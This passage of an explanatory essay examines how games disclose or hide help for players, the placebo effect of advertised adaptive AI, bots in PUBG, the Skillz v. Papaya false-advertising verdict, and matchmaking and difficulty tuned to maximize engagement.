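Results from other experiments are mostly similar. *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games* (Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of help for weaker players, mainly in shooters and racing games. Telling players about the help did not reduce enjoyment, and in several studies players who knew about it felt more competent. But in some experiments, help had drawbacks for the player who received it, including lower self-esteem and less sense of achievement.

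In *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* (Sako, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025), four people with upper limb disabilities and five without played one-on-one matches in a shooter made for the study. The game could steer a player's crosshair towards the opponent, with three levels of help depending on the player's skill. The researchers varied whether the game gave this help and whether they disclosed it, giving four conditions.

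Without help, the disabled players finished an average of 556 points behind and won at most one match per condition. With help, the average gap was between 282 and 344 points, and they won three to five. Both groups also found the assisted matches fairer and more enjoyable. Telling players about the help made no noticeable difference to the results or the ratings.

Even so, seven of the nine players thought the game should disclose the help. The disabled players saw no need to hide it. Novices without disabilities wanted to know because knowing would help them accept a loss, while skilled players didn't much care, since they expected to win. So people may want to know about help even if knowing doesn't change how much they enjoy a match. With only nine players, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect on enjoyment.

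Sako and colleagues also showed recordings of the matches to 29 spectators, 17 with disabilities. They, too, rated the assisted matches fairer and more enjoyable. Spectators without disabilities were harsher about the unassisted matches, possibly because they assumed that disabled players must need help.

In the penguin races between friends, every catch-up device had a visible effect and players still enjoyed several of them, so help doesn't have to be secret to be popular. But the experiment didn't test hidden versions, so it can't show whether players would have liked any of the devices more or less had they been hidden.

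One weak piece of evidence favours keeping help secret. *Assistance in Games* (Lusty, 2026), a student dissertation, compared versions of a platform game with no help, invisible help and visible help. Invisible help consistently improved players' experience and their opinion of their own skill. The finding about skill makes sense, because players who don't know about the help can take all the credit.

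### A game that only claimed to adapt

The best evidence on how an announcement affects players comes from *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (2015), in which Denisova and Cairns tested whether people would enjoy the benefits of an adaptive AI that did not exist. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where a dummy treatment can make patients feel better because they expect it to.

The experiment used *Don't Starve*, in which the player gathers food and materials and tries to survive among monsters. The game creates a new random map each time. Twenty-one students with little or no experience of it played two 20-minute sessions. The experimenter described one session as having adaptive AI, which would match the world to the player's performance, and the other as standard. The order varied between players. In fact, both sessions used the same random process, and neither adapted to the player.

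After each session, the players filled in a questionnaire about *immersion*, or how involved they felt in the game, with possible scores from 31 to 155. The average was 119.9 for the session with the imaginary AI and 111.9 for the other session, a difference that chance would produce only about one time in a hundred. Players felt more mentally involved and more cut off from the room, but they did not find the game significantly more challenging.

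When asked which session was harder, 11 players chose the "adaptive" one and 10 chose the standard one. Some thought the AI had put useful objects nearby when they needed them, while others thought it had moved their favourite materials further away. One player saw a spider approach the campfire on the first night and run off. Three spiders attacked on the second night, and the player concluded that the AI had changed its tactics because nobody had chased the first one. Every player was surprised to learn the truth.

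Players who compare two sessions may look for differences or give the answer they think the researcher wants. Denisova and Cairns therefore ran a second experiment with 40 new players, who each played once. Half heard about the adaptive AI and half did not. Immersion averaged 124.2 in the group that expected adaptive AI and 116.0 in the other, again a gap of about eight points.

The players who expected adaptation also thought they had seen it. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 3.5 to the statement that the game matched the challenge to their skills, while the other group gave it 2.5. For the statement that the game changed when they did too well or too badly, the averages were 3.2 and 1.9. A few had doubts, and one pointed out that it was hard to spot a change in a random world. The second experiment doesn't completely rule out a wish to please, since half the players had just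 heard a researcher describe a promising feature.

### What this means for playtests

When a studio asks testers about a new opponent, their answers partly reflect what they expected of it. If staff say they have improved the AI, ratings may go up even if the code hasn't changed. Denisova and Cairns add that playtesters are bound to expect something new even if nobody says so, and that people may enjoy a sequel more just because they expect it to be better than the last game.

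Testers' expectations distort the results less when a studio compares two versions and tells both groups of testers the same thing. If both groups of *Halo* testers heard the same introduction, for example, expectations can't explain why the tough enemies seemed more intelligent than the weak ones. But expectations could have raised both ratings, so neither reliably measures how clever the enemies would seem to an ordinary customer.

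A game can also create expectations by itself. The soldiers' shouts in *Company of Heroes* probably led players to look for teamwork, much as the experimenter's script led players to look for adaptation.

Denisova and Cairns recommend a safeguard used in medical research, in which neither the participant nor the person running the session knows which treatment the participant is getting. They admit this is difficult in playtests. A studio can at least keep the people who built a new opponent out of the room and give every tester the same neutral script.

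### Does a full explanation break the spell?

In the placebo studies, players received a deliberately vague description of the adaptive AI, so they could imagine whatever they liked. A precise explanation might have spoiled the effect by making the feature seem unfair or dull.

In an earlier study, *Adaptation in Digital Games*, the same researchers tested a real adaptation that players didn't know about (Denisova and Cairns, 2015). They changed the speed of a game's countdown timer to suit each player's performance. Players with this timer felt more immersed than those with an ordinary one.

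Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, then combined real and imaginary adaptation in one experiment. They recruited 120 people to play *Nightmares*, a game in which a boy shoots zombie toys, with a timer that appeared to give them 90 seconds. For half the players, the timer ran slower if they were doing badly and faster if they were doing well, but too subtly for them to notice. The rest had a normal timer. Within each half, a third of the players were told nothing about the timer, a third were told that it adjusted to their performance, and a third were told how it adjusted.

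The adaptive timer increased immersion, and so did telling players about it. Players who got the full explanation were significantly more immersed than those who were told nothing. Players who were told only that the timer adapted fell in between, with no clear difference from either group. The researchers had predicted that more detail would reduce immersion, but found no sign of this.

What players were told also affected their scores. Those told nothing averaged 336 points, compared with 408 for those told only that the timer adapted and 384 for those given the full explanation. So a studio can't avoid the problem just by measuring scores instead of surveying players. Some players who knew about the timer said they had tried to extend their time to shoot more toys, the kind of exploitation studios hide their rules to prevent.

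The second experiment in the 2019 paper tested whether the effect wears off. Sixty people played *Trick or Treat*, a game about a girl collecting sweets from monsters. For half of them, later levels became easier or harder depending on how they had done, while the other half played without this adjustment. Half of each group were told that the game adapted. Both the real adjustment and the announcement raised immersion, and the benefit of the announcement was still there after 20 minutes.

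In both experiments, a false announcement seemed to work about as well as a true one. Players were responding to their belief in a helpful feature, so these results don't show that they value honesty. With only 15 or 20 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest difference between true and false claims. Players also had little chance to catch a lie in 20 minutes. Denisova and Cairns warn that a studio that advertised a feature its game lacked would damage its reputation.

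### An opponent announced as superhuman

Telling players about an opponent's strength may have a different effect. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, had 32 people play *StarCraft II* against a professional-level program. Some players were told it had superhuman abilities, while others faced a superhuman version without warning. Players then rated its fairness from 1 to 5, along with their trust in it, which covered their willingness to play it again or learn from it.

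| Players | Fairness, not told | Fairness, told | Trust, not told | Trust, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 3.50 | 2.20 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| Intermediate | 4.25 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Experts | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.60 |

Players of every skill level considered the program less fair when they knew about its abilities, but novices and experts trusted it more. Because another group faced a program at human level, each average comes from only about three or four people, and one player with strong feelings could shift it by a whole point.

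Still, the fairness ratings are a reason not to assume that openness always makes an advantage acceptable. These players learned that their opponent was stronger than any human, but they had not asked for such an opponent. Someone who selects a *StarCraft II* opponent labelled "Cheater" gets similar information but has also chosen that opponent. Johnson's defence of difficulty levels depends on both the choice and the label.

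### What exactly should a studio disclose?

A studio can reveal that help exists, how it works, when it acts or who receives it, without revealing all four. For example, an online game can announce that some participants are bots without labelling any of them.

| What players learn | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help exists | The game adapts to the player | Tested in the placebo studies and both 2019 experiments |
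| How it works | The clock slows down for low scores | Tested in the 2019 timer experiment |
| When it acts | An icon lights up while the clock is slow | Visible in the penguin races, but with no hidden version to compare |
| Who receives it | A label appears beside the helped player's name | Partly tested by Sako and colleagues |

In a match between two people, the players usually know which of them is weaker, so revealing that the game helps the weaker player comes close to revealing who gets the help. In a large online match, a studio could keep private who gets help. That might spare newcomers some embarrassment, but anyone who lost to a newcomer would wonder whether the game had helped the newcomer win.

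Telling players when help acts could do more harm than telling them that it exists. Suppose a hidden trick causes three in every ten of a player's narrow escapes. A player who knows only that the trick exists can still believe that any particular escape was probably genuine. If an icon lit up each time the trick acted, the player would know which escapes were not genuine. Denisova and Cairns told players about adaptation before the game began, but did not test a signal like this.

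Adjusting the score is the simplest open handicap, but it has attracted little research. In golf, a weaker player gets a better adjusted score while everyone plays the same course. Gordon and colleagues classified 27 methods from the studies they reviewed, and none adjusted the score while leaving both sides' play unchanged. Some games already use this kind of handicap. In *Ultimate Chicken Horse*, friends can agree to give one player extra points for a successful run, so everyone knows who gets the help and how much it is worth.

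It isn't clear how far this applies to a computer opponent that holds back. When a game helps one person against another, somebody may lose because of it. Nobody is wronged when a program loses, so players should have less reason to call the help unfair. Many people who played *Trick or Treat* saw it this way, saying that such help would improve single-player games but doubting its use in multiplayer ones. But a player who beats a human rival with the game's help has usually still beaten someone who was trying to win, which isn't true when a program throws the game.

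The players in the 2019 experiments fought computer enemies, but they heard only that the game adapted to them, which sounds like a selling point. They might have reacted very differently if they had heard that the monsters would go easy on them when they struggled, even though both descriptions could fit the same program. Denisova and Cairns suggest testing other wordings. Dill's claim that nobody likes being patronized would be easy to test in the same way, by giving two groups the same opponent and telling only one group that it will let them win.

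## What happens when computer opponents pass as people?

An online game can also hide a weak computer opponent by making it look like a person. Players who beat it may believe they have beaten someone who was trying to win. The studio behind *PUBG: Battlegrounds* was fairly open about this. Players knew that some matches contained bots, but not which opponents were bots. Papaya Gaming, which ran cash tournaments on mobile phones, told customers that it had no bots, and in July 2026 a US court ordered it to pay a competitor $719 million.

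### Easy targets in *PUBG*

*PUBG*, released in 2017, puts dozens of people on one map, where they try to outlive everyone else. As the game aged, experienced players came to dominate it, and beginners who kept dying early had little reason to return. In 2020 the studio began adding bots to some matches. It tuned them to be slightly worse than the average player, according to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*. People who wanted only human opponents could choose modes without bots.

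Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu studied the effects in *Interlopers or Catalysts?* (2026), in the journal *Information Systems Research*, using records of 3,798 people who played on PCs between December 2019 and August 2020. Those who met bots spent 49.3 percent more time in the game each week than those who did not, and played 16.7 percent more matches. They also spent 27.7 percent more time playing with friends, according to *Fake it until they make it* (2026), a summary from Yang's university, George Mason.

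The effect was strongest among novices, but experienced players also played more. Yang attributes the experienced players' increase to beginners staying long enough to improve, which gave the experts more good opponents. But the records end only months after the bots arrived, so few beginners could have become experts by then.

The researchers could not choose which players met bots, so they compared how two groups changed over time. Players in the first group met a bot at some point and from then on played only matches with bots, while those in the second never met any. Suppose the first group's weekly playing time rises from 10 minutes to 16, and the second group's from 10 to 12. The first group's time would probably have risen by the same 2 minutes without bots, so the researchers attribute the other 4 minutes of its increase to them. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, works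 only if the groups would have changed in the same way without bots.

Yang and her colleagues describe several tests of that assumption in *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"*. The share of matches that people played with friends did not diverge between the groups in the eight weeks before the first bot match. Earlier playing habits did not consistently predict who would meet bots or when. The results also held when the researchers paired players with similar habits. A hidden difference would have to change one player's odds of meeting bots in a pair by a factor of about 1.8 to explain away the effect on playing time.

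Such a difference is possible because some players may have chosen which kind of match to join. One of the ten players the researchers interviewed said that after frustrating losses, "I like jumping into AI matches instead". People who look for an easier match when they are losing may be more determined to keep playing than people who give up, and this might not show in their earlier habits.

The way the researchers defined the groups could also exaggerate the effect. Everyone who met their first bot in a given week must have played that week, but some people in the comparison group may not have. In the week of the first bot match, the share of matches played with friends rose by about 33 percentage points. Over the next eight weeks the increase was only 8 to 11 points, which is a better guide to any lasting effect.

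### How much more did people play?

The percentages are uncertain because the main calculation uses logarithms, which are undefined for zero, and players often had weeks without a match. The usual workarounds give results that can't safely be read as percentages. When the researchers switched to a method that can handle zeros, the estimated increase in matches rose from 16.7 percent to 78.1 percent. In absolute terms, the bots added about a quarter of a match and two and a half minutes of play per person per week. The evidence that people who met bots played more is fairly good, but the 50 percent figure is only a rough estimate.

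The Covid-19 pandemic began in the middle of the study and kept many people at home. Comparing the groups week by week removes anything that affected both equally. When the researchers adjusted for the number of confirmed US cases instead of comparing week by week, the estimated effect on playing time shrank by about two fifths. It isn't clear which estimate is closer to the truth.

Yang and her colleagues think the disguise was important. In their account, players who can't tell bots from people take their wins as a sign that they are improving. They feel more confident and more useful to their team, so they play more. Yang told George Mason University that an obviously artificial opponent might make the achievement "feel less valuable". But the study did not include matches with labelled bots, so we can't tell from it whether weak opponents would have worked just as well with a label.

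The evidence for confidence is also indirect. The researchers measured it by the average distance from which a player eliminated opponents, because long shots are difficult. A clumsy bot is probably easier to hit from far away, so this distance could increase even if the player felt no more confident. The same measure suggests that the bots were much worse than slightly below average, because they eliminated opponents from an average of 2.7 metres, and 92.5 percent of the players in the sample had a longer average.

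*PUBG* players could also check the game's records after a match to see which opponents had been bots. Several interviewees knew they had been fighting weaker opponents and still enjoyed it. One used these matches to try out weapons and tactics without pressure. For such players, the bots may have been useful because they were easy to beat.

### Opponents that never played

A studio may also need bots to fill empty places. An article in Game Developer argues that games like *PUBG* added them mainly because they were running out of players. Yang and her colleagues found little sign of this on PCs, where an average of at least 190,000 people were online at once during the study and waiting times did not noticeably change. But a new company with few customers does have too few players. If a tournament needs ten people of similar skill and only four are waiting, those four may leave before it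 can start.

Papaya faced this problem in 2019, when it began offering games such as *Solitaire Cash* and *Bingo Cash*. Customers paid to enter a tournament, each played under the same starting conditions, and the highest scores won money. An opponent in such a game can be just a name, a profile and a score in a list of results, so Papaya didn't need a program that could play solitaire. Denise Cote, the judge in the case, described its bots as "essentially scores designated by Papaya's algorithms". The law professor Rebecca Tushnet quotes her in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (2026).

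Skillz, an older company with similar games, sued Papaya in March 2024 for false advertising. In October 2025, Cote refused to dismiss the case without a trial. Her opinion, *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (2025), mostly takes disputed facts in Skillz's favour, as the law requires at that stage. But Papaya did not dispute that it had used bots from 2019 until at least November 2023.

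The company used two kinds of bots. *Liquidity bots* filled empty places so that tournaments finished quickly and players could enter new ones. *Tailored bots* gave a chosen customer a win, a loss or a particular rank. In a tournament with tailored bots, that customer was the only human.

If a customer scores 6,000 points in a tournament of eight and the company wants them to finish third, the program only has to give two bots higher scores and five bots lower ones. The outcome-targeting agents in board games had to predict where their moves would lead, and they often missed their target. A program that sets the scores after the customer has finished can always produce the intended result, and the customer can't change it by playing better.

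After the trial, Cote put the number of tournaments with tailored bots at over 630 million, about a quarter of the 2.6 billion that Papaya ran from 2021 to 2024. About 11 million people and more than 13 million bots played in Papaya's games over those years. More than 7.3 million of those people played in at least one tournament that Papaya had arranged for them to win, and over half played in one that it had arranged for them to lose. Papaya advertised that it had awarded $6.7 billion in prizes, but customers received only about $2 billion.

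Bots also changed how the company made money. Suppose five people each pay $10 to enter and the winner gets $40. The company keeps $10 whoever wins, which is $2 per customer. If one customer plays against four bots instead, the company keeps the customer's $10 when a bot wins and loses $30 when the customer wins. If it lets the customer win one time in five, it still makes an average of $2 per customer, but it can make more by letting them win less often.

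### What customers heard when they asked

Some customers guessed that Papaya was using bots. When they asked whether they were playing against people, the company replied more than 200 times between 2021 and 2023 that "we do not use bots". It also told one customer who asked whether every opponent was real that controlling tournaments by hand "would not be fair to other players".

Papaya told customer service staff in an internal memo to pass any complaint about bots or AI to management. It deleted posts about bots from its Facebook group and closed the accounts of two people who had voiced suspicions. Its chief technology officer wrote that one of them "smells like trouble". Another employee criticised a colleague for not closing the account of someone who had complained about bots and asked for a refund.

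Complaints led Papaya's executives to worry that customers were noticing the bots, so they made the bots' profiles look more human. One employee accepted that the company needed bots but wanted their winning margins to be "smaller and less obvious to our players".

A witness for Papaya called the denials "an unfortunate mistake" by the firm that handled its customer support. Papaya's executives did not confirm this and refused to answer questions about the case, citing their right to remain silent.

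Customers had no match records that identified the bots, so they could not tell Papaya's false denials from honest ones like those from *Puzzle Quest*'s developers.

### Papaya's defence

Papaya argued that its advertisements had never expressly promised games without bots. Cote answered that the advertisements should be judged by how a reasonable customer would understand them. The company had called its tournaments "fair" and "skill-based", shown people playing, and described its participants as "players" and "individuals". A jury could decide that these words meant only humans were competing.

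The company also hired an expert, who concluded that skill affected the results more than chance did, with or without bots. This may well have been true on average, since about three quarters of the tournaments had no tailored bots, and people who played well would still have done better in those. But Cote pointed out that with tailored bots, Papaya could decide whether someone won, however well or badly that person played, which means that the result didn't have to depend on either skill or chance.

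Papaya claimed it had "no vested interest" in who won, and defended this by saying that it made less money from sessions with bots because bots paid no entry fees. Its experts added that the bots increased the total prize money customers received. Cote left both points to the jury. In *claims about game provider's bot use in "fair" and "skill-based" games* (2025), Tushnet asks whether customers ended up with more money or just played more games. Someone who wins an extra $80 in prizes after paying an extra $100 in fees is $20 worse off.

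Finally, Papaya said that bots were so common in the industry that customers fully expected them. In Weizberg's interview for the Israeli newspaper Globes, *Papaya Gaming's founder fights for the empire* (2026), one of the company's founders still defended this position after the trial. He called such bots a common tactic and said "we did not operate in the dark". Cote had already found that the argument did not address the evidence of deception. It is also hard to see why the company would deny something more than 200 times if its customers already expected it.

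Skillz commissioned two surveys of what customers expected. In one, 400 people who had played such games watched a Papaya advertisement, and 45.8 percent thought the game had only human players. After they read a description that combined several of Papaya's statements, 60 percent thought so. The survey had no comparison group, and Tushnet suggests it should also have tested an advertisement that described only the rules.

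The other survey asked 500 people how they would react if they learned that some of their supposedly human opponents were bots. For comparison, it also asked about having to wait an hour for results. It asked half of the people whether they would continue playing and the other half whether they would stop.

| Response | Some opponents were bots | One-hour wait for results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely to continue | 51.2% | 40.8% |
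| Likely to stop | 66.8% | 54.8% |

Bots put off more people than a long wait did, but only by 10 to 12 percentage points. Tushnet notes that the wording of the question made a slightly bigger difference. Papaya objected that the survey measured how people felt about having been deceived, not how they felt about bots. The criticism is fair if the aim is to predict how people would react to a game whose bots were disclosed from the start.

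### The verdict and the debt

On April 23, 2026, a jury found Papaya liable and awarded Skillz $420 million in damages. That is the largest award ever made under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*. The jury also advised the court that Papaya had made $719 million in unjust profits, and in July Cote awarded Skillz that amount. Regulatory Oversight's *When Skill-Based Isn't* (2026) explains that Skillz can take either the profits or the damages, but not both. Papaya must also pay about $10.1 million in legal fees.

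The $719 million is an estimate of what Papaya gained, not what its customers lost. Skillz's expert found that Skillz had spent 2.1 times as much as Papaya to attract each paying customer, and attributed the whole difference to bots. Papaya replied that it might simply have had better games, marketing and loyalty programmes. Cote let the jury hear the estimate because Papaya had not shown that the expert overlooked anything that would change it much. The money goes to Skillz rather than to the people who paid to enter rigged tournaments. Skillz's revenue fell from $384 million to $152 million in two years, while Papaya's rose from $163 million to $461 million.

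Papaya said in a statement that it was pursuing all its options, including an appeal, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming*. An appeal is risky because Cote wrote that she would double the damages to $840 million if Skillz could not receive the profits.

In August, Papaya asked a US bankruptcy court in Delaware for protection, according to Law360's *Papaya Gaming Files Ch. 15 To Shield Against $719M Verdict*. The Jerusalem Post's *Papaya Gaming wins temporary stay after $719 million US judgment* reports that the company also won a temporary stay in Israel, where it is based, and said it would put funds under court supervision during its appeal.

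In October, the Delaware court barred Papaya from moving money out of its US accounts. The court found that Papaya had sent more than $70 million to Israel before the trial, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026). On November 17, a court in Tel Aviv considered Papaya's latest plan for settling its debts, which Skillz opposed. The judge wanted to keep Papaya operating and said that Skillz had to offer a concrete alternative, as Shafir reported for Globes in *A hen that lays golden eggs* (2026).

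### Why the court did not ban bots

Skillz also asked Cote to ban Papaya from using bots. She refused because Skillz had proved false advertising but had not proved that using bots was illegal in itself. She also refused to make Papaya spend six months showing every user a notice about its past conduct. The false advertising had ended more than two years earlier, nobody had shown how many current users had seen it, and the notice would have promoted Skillz over its other competitors.

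Papaya could in principle have used bots if it had told the truth about them, but Cote found that it could not have entered the market that way. App stores and payment companies dealt with Papaya on the understanding that its games were contests of skill. A company that admitted to choosing winners in games played for money might have had to follow gambling laws, and its customers would have known that they were playing against the company.

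*PUBG*'s studio had much less to lose by being open about its bots. Its players might lose a match to a bot, but they had paid no entry fee and were not competing for a cash prize. If the studio had lied about the bots, it would have deceived its players, but it would not have taken their money in a contest they could not win.

The studio also had much less control over who won. It could make a match easier by adding bots with poor aim, but players still had to find and shoot them, then survive the remaining people, so playing better improved their chances. Papaya's tailored bots made customers win or lose as the company had chosen, however well they played. Customers on a losing streak sometimes received an arranged win to keep them paying for more tournaments. They got real prize money but couldn't tell from the win how well they had played.

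Papaya's liquidity bots are a less clear-cut case. They filled empty places, as bots do in many online games, and the court's opinions don't describe them as aiming for a particular result. But a customer who finished behind a bot lost to a score that no person had earned. A company could avoid this by filling those places with scores that real people had achieved with the same cards, and telling customers that it did so.

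## Is an opponent still limited if it is tuned to keep people playing?

Papaya's program had a bounded objective in each rigged tournament, but the company's own objective was unbounded, because more entry fees were always better. Papaya gave people on losing streaks a win to keep them paying.

A studio that deceives nobody can end up with a similar arrangement. Suppose a chess opponent aims to win half its games against each customer, and a second program changes that target every night to whatever keeps people playing longest. If people play longest when they win 60 percent of their games, the opponent will start losing 60 percent. If they play longest when they lose 80 percent and win just often enough to keep hoping, the opponent will start winning 80 percent. The opponent is still as limited as before in any single game, but the tuning program is an agent that maximizes playing time,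 and the opponent's target is one of the things it can change to do that.

### How EA chose the difficulty of a puzzle game

EA built a tuning program of this kind for some of its mobile games. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked in a puzzle game with more than 200 levels. Players match coloured pieces as in *Puzzle Quest*, but have no opponent. The program controls the difficulty by choosing one of 100 starting boards. At one level, players won 75 percent of the time on the easiest board and 15 percent on the hardest.

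The method treats a player's progress as a graph of states, each consisting of a level and an attempt number, such as the third attempt at level 40. The player can win and move on to level 41, lose and make a fourth attempt, or quit, which EA defined as not playing for seven days. From past records, the program estimates the chance that a player in that state will quit after a win, $c^W$, or after a loss, $c^L$. If $w$ is the chance of winning the round, the expected number of rounds from that point on is

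$$R = 1 + w(1-c^W)R_{\text{win}} + (1-w)(1-c^L)R_{\text{lose}}$$

The 1 counts the current round, and $R_{\text{win}}$ and $R_{\text{lose}}$ are the expected numbers of rounds from the next state after a win or a loss. The program works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the $w$ that makes $R$ largest in each state.

Since $R$ rises or falls in a straight line as $w$ changes, the best choice is always at one end of the range. If a win leads to more rounds than a loss, the program wants the easiest board, and otherwise it wants the hardest. It has no reason to aim for anything in between. (In practice, EA's system picked at random from the five most suitable boards, so that players didn't keep getting the same one.)

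One example has two states, a player's first and second attempts at a level near the end of a game. Anyone who wins plays exactly two more rounds. After a first loss, 10 percent of players quit, and after a second loss everyone does. The program can set the chance of winning anywhere from 15 to 75 percent.

On the second attempt, a win brings two more rounds and a loss brings none, so the program picks the easiest board, which gives an expected 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 rounds. On the first attempt, a win still brings two more rounds, but a loss brings 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 on average, so the program picks the hardest board.

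Players play an average of 3.21 rounds this way, compared with 3.06 if both boards are easy, but their chance of ever passing the level falls from 92 to 72 percent. The 5 percent increase in rounds comes from making people repeat a level, and more than three times as many of them give up before the end.

If a win led to 20 more rounds instead of two, the program would choose the easy board both times, because each player who quit would take away many more potential rounds. So the same objective can help players who have most of the game ahead of them and delay those who have nearly finished. EA's team chose to count rounds partly because this keeps the program from making the game so easy that players rush through it.

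EA tested the system against randomly chosen boards, first on 10 percent of players, then on 40 and finally on 70 percent. Players with the tuned boards played 4.4 to 7.9 percent more rounds, depending on the phase and the type of phone, and spent 4.4 to 9.0 percent more time in the game. Revenue didn't change significantly. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mostly kept people playing who were about to quit, and that such people rarely spend money. That would mean much of the gain came from making the game easier, but they don't report how often the program chose hard boards. They also didn't ask players whether they enjoyed the game more.

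The team wanted the adjustment to be invisible, so that players would not feel "coddled or abused". They chose not to change a level's goal because players would notice on their next attempt and take less pride in winning. EA's denials in the class action over *FIFA* concerned its sports games, so they don't conflict with this.

### Choosing people instead of boards

Studios can also keep people playing an online game by choosing who plays whom. They usually try to match people of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), another paper from EA, proposed choosing the pairs that make the fewest people quit. In one of EA's games, 5.1 percent of players stopped for at least a week after three losses in a row, but only about 2.7 percent did after two losses and then a win. Among players who had won two in a row, 3.7 percent stopped after winning the next game and 4.9 percent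 after losing it.

Suppose the system can pair someone who has just lost twice with someone who has just won twice. The two players' risks of quitting add up to about 7.6 percent if the first player wins and 8.8 percent if the second does. A system tuned to keep people playing would therefore favor giving the player on a losing streak a weaker opponent. Unlike Papaya, it doesn't fix the result, but it makes that player more likely to win, for a similar reason.

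In a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches, matching people to keep them playing retained an average of 0.7 percent more players after each round than matching by skill. According to the paper, a company could replace this objective with playing time or even spending. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) have since tried the general idea on real players, deploying the system described in *EnMatch* in two online games.

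*Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei, describes a way to plan a series of matches instead of one at a time. Using games from the chess site Lichess, they estimate that this could increase engagement by 4 to 6 percent compared with matching by skill. Lei says in a 2026 INFORMS press release, *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing*, that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing".

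In the study's model, letting people pay for an advantage over their opponents can also increase engagement when most players have little skill. Many players consider such advantages unfair, but a system that maximized only engagement would not account for that.

### An easier game that earned more

The best field evidence on easing a game for people who are about to quit comes from another mobile puzzle game. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses an experiment that the game's publisher ran on about 330,000 players. The game was free, but players could buy coins and spend them on puzzle help, extra lives or access to new levels. Starting at level 40, players reached a "gate" every 20 levels, where they had to wait five days or pay about $1 to continue.

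All the players in the experiment had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. The publisher randomly chose about 42 percent of them to get easier boards, with more pieces of the same colour next to each other. Every midnight, the program recalculated the difficulty for each of these players, making the boards easier the less they had played in the past week.

| First day of the experiment | Normal boards | Easier boards |
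| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds won | 37% | 51% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Rounds in which players used paid-for or free extras | 2.3% | 2.0% |

After a month, people with the easier boards had played about ten more rounds than the others and played on one more day. They also spent more money, which the publisher had not expected. They needed less help with each puzzle, but they played more puzzles and were more willing to pay at the gates. Ascarza and colleagues estimate the gain at 7 or 8 cents per player over 30 days. Their estimate relies partly on typical advertising prices because the publisher did not share its own.

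This tuning rule had a limit that EA's lacked. Anyone who had played at least 20 rounds in the past week got normal boards, so the program no longer adjusted the game to increase their playing time. EA's formula counts a player's five-hundredth round of the week the same as the first. But the publisher could move its cutoff at any time, and it was tracking revenue. Columbia Business School's *Easier Games, More Revenue* advises other companies to make their games easier, especially for players who might leave.

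### Is playing time a fair test of enjoyment?

There is a good case that an opponent tuned to keep people playing is still limited. People play games in their free time, have plenty of others to choose from and can stop whenever they want. In the publisher's experiment, the game let people who had nearly given up win half their rounds. They came back more often, and nobody's game became harder. The company also made money, but it would be odd to call the tuning exploitation for that reason alone.

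Measuring playing time also accounts for players who leave without complaining. There has long been a dispute over how closely the shooter series *Call of Duty* should match players by skill. In early 2024, its publisher, Activision, loosened the matching for half of its North American players in *Modern Warfare III*. *Deprioritizing skill-based matchmaking turned Call of Duty into the bad place* (Kerr, 2024) reports that these players did not know they were in a test. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) reports that 80 percent of the players in the study became more likely to quit during a match. CharlieIntel's *Activision explains why skill-based matchmaking remains in Call of Duty* notes that return rates fell for 90 percent of players, and by more than one percentage point among those of low and middling skill.

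According to PC Gamer's *Black Ops 7 will finally ditch aggressive skill-based matchmaking*, the loudest critics of matching by skill tend to be very good players, who would face more weak opponents without it. A studio that relied only on its forums for feedback could have made the game worse for almost everyone else.

Activision's result also raises a doubt about EA's simulation, in which random pairing kept about as many players as matching by skill. In the simulation, an opponent affected whether someone quit only through the win, loss or draw, so a crushing defeat had the same effect as a narrow one.

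Playing time is an unreliable measure of enjoyment because it can rise for other reasons. People may keep playing out of habit, because they don't want to waste the effort they've already put in, or because they feel unable to stop. In the two-state example, players played more rounds because they failed more often. In the publisher's game, people paid to skip a delay that the publisher had created. More play doesn't necessarily make people better at the game either. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* notes that designers of difficulty adjustment have aimed at engagement and satisfaction, not lasting skill.

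Players usually can't tell which aim a system serves. A game may give them an easy board to cheer them up or to bring them to the next gate in a good mood, or the board may be easy by chance. Many *League of Legends* players believe that the game puts people on losing streaks into a "losers queue" with bad teammates. Dot Esports' *Get good* reports that Matt Leung-Harrison, a lead designer at Riot Games, denied this and said the system matches people by rating alone. Gamepressure's *Does LoL Have 'Losers Queue'?* quotes one player's reply that this meant nothing "until we see the algorithms". The suspicion may well be another false alarm, but the player is right that a denial can't settle it.

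*Call of Duty* players briefly got more say in how they were matched. In October 2025, after a public test, the studio Treyarch announced that matchmaking in *Black Ops 7* would mostly ignore skill. At launch, players could choose between "Open" matches, where skill hardly counted, and "Standard" matches, where it did, but only one playlist was Standard (Pure Xbox, *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7*, 2025). A year later, *Modern Warfare 4* seems to have shipped with only skill-based matches. Its multiplayer director, Joe Cecot, said the goal was that "every match is a good match" but would not discuss exactly how the system worked (Kotzer, *Modern Warfare Director Says 'Perfect' Matchmaking A Pipe Dream*, 2026).

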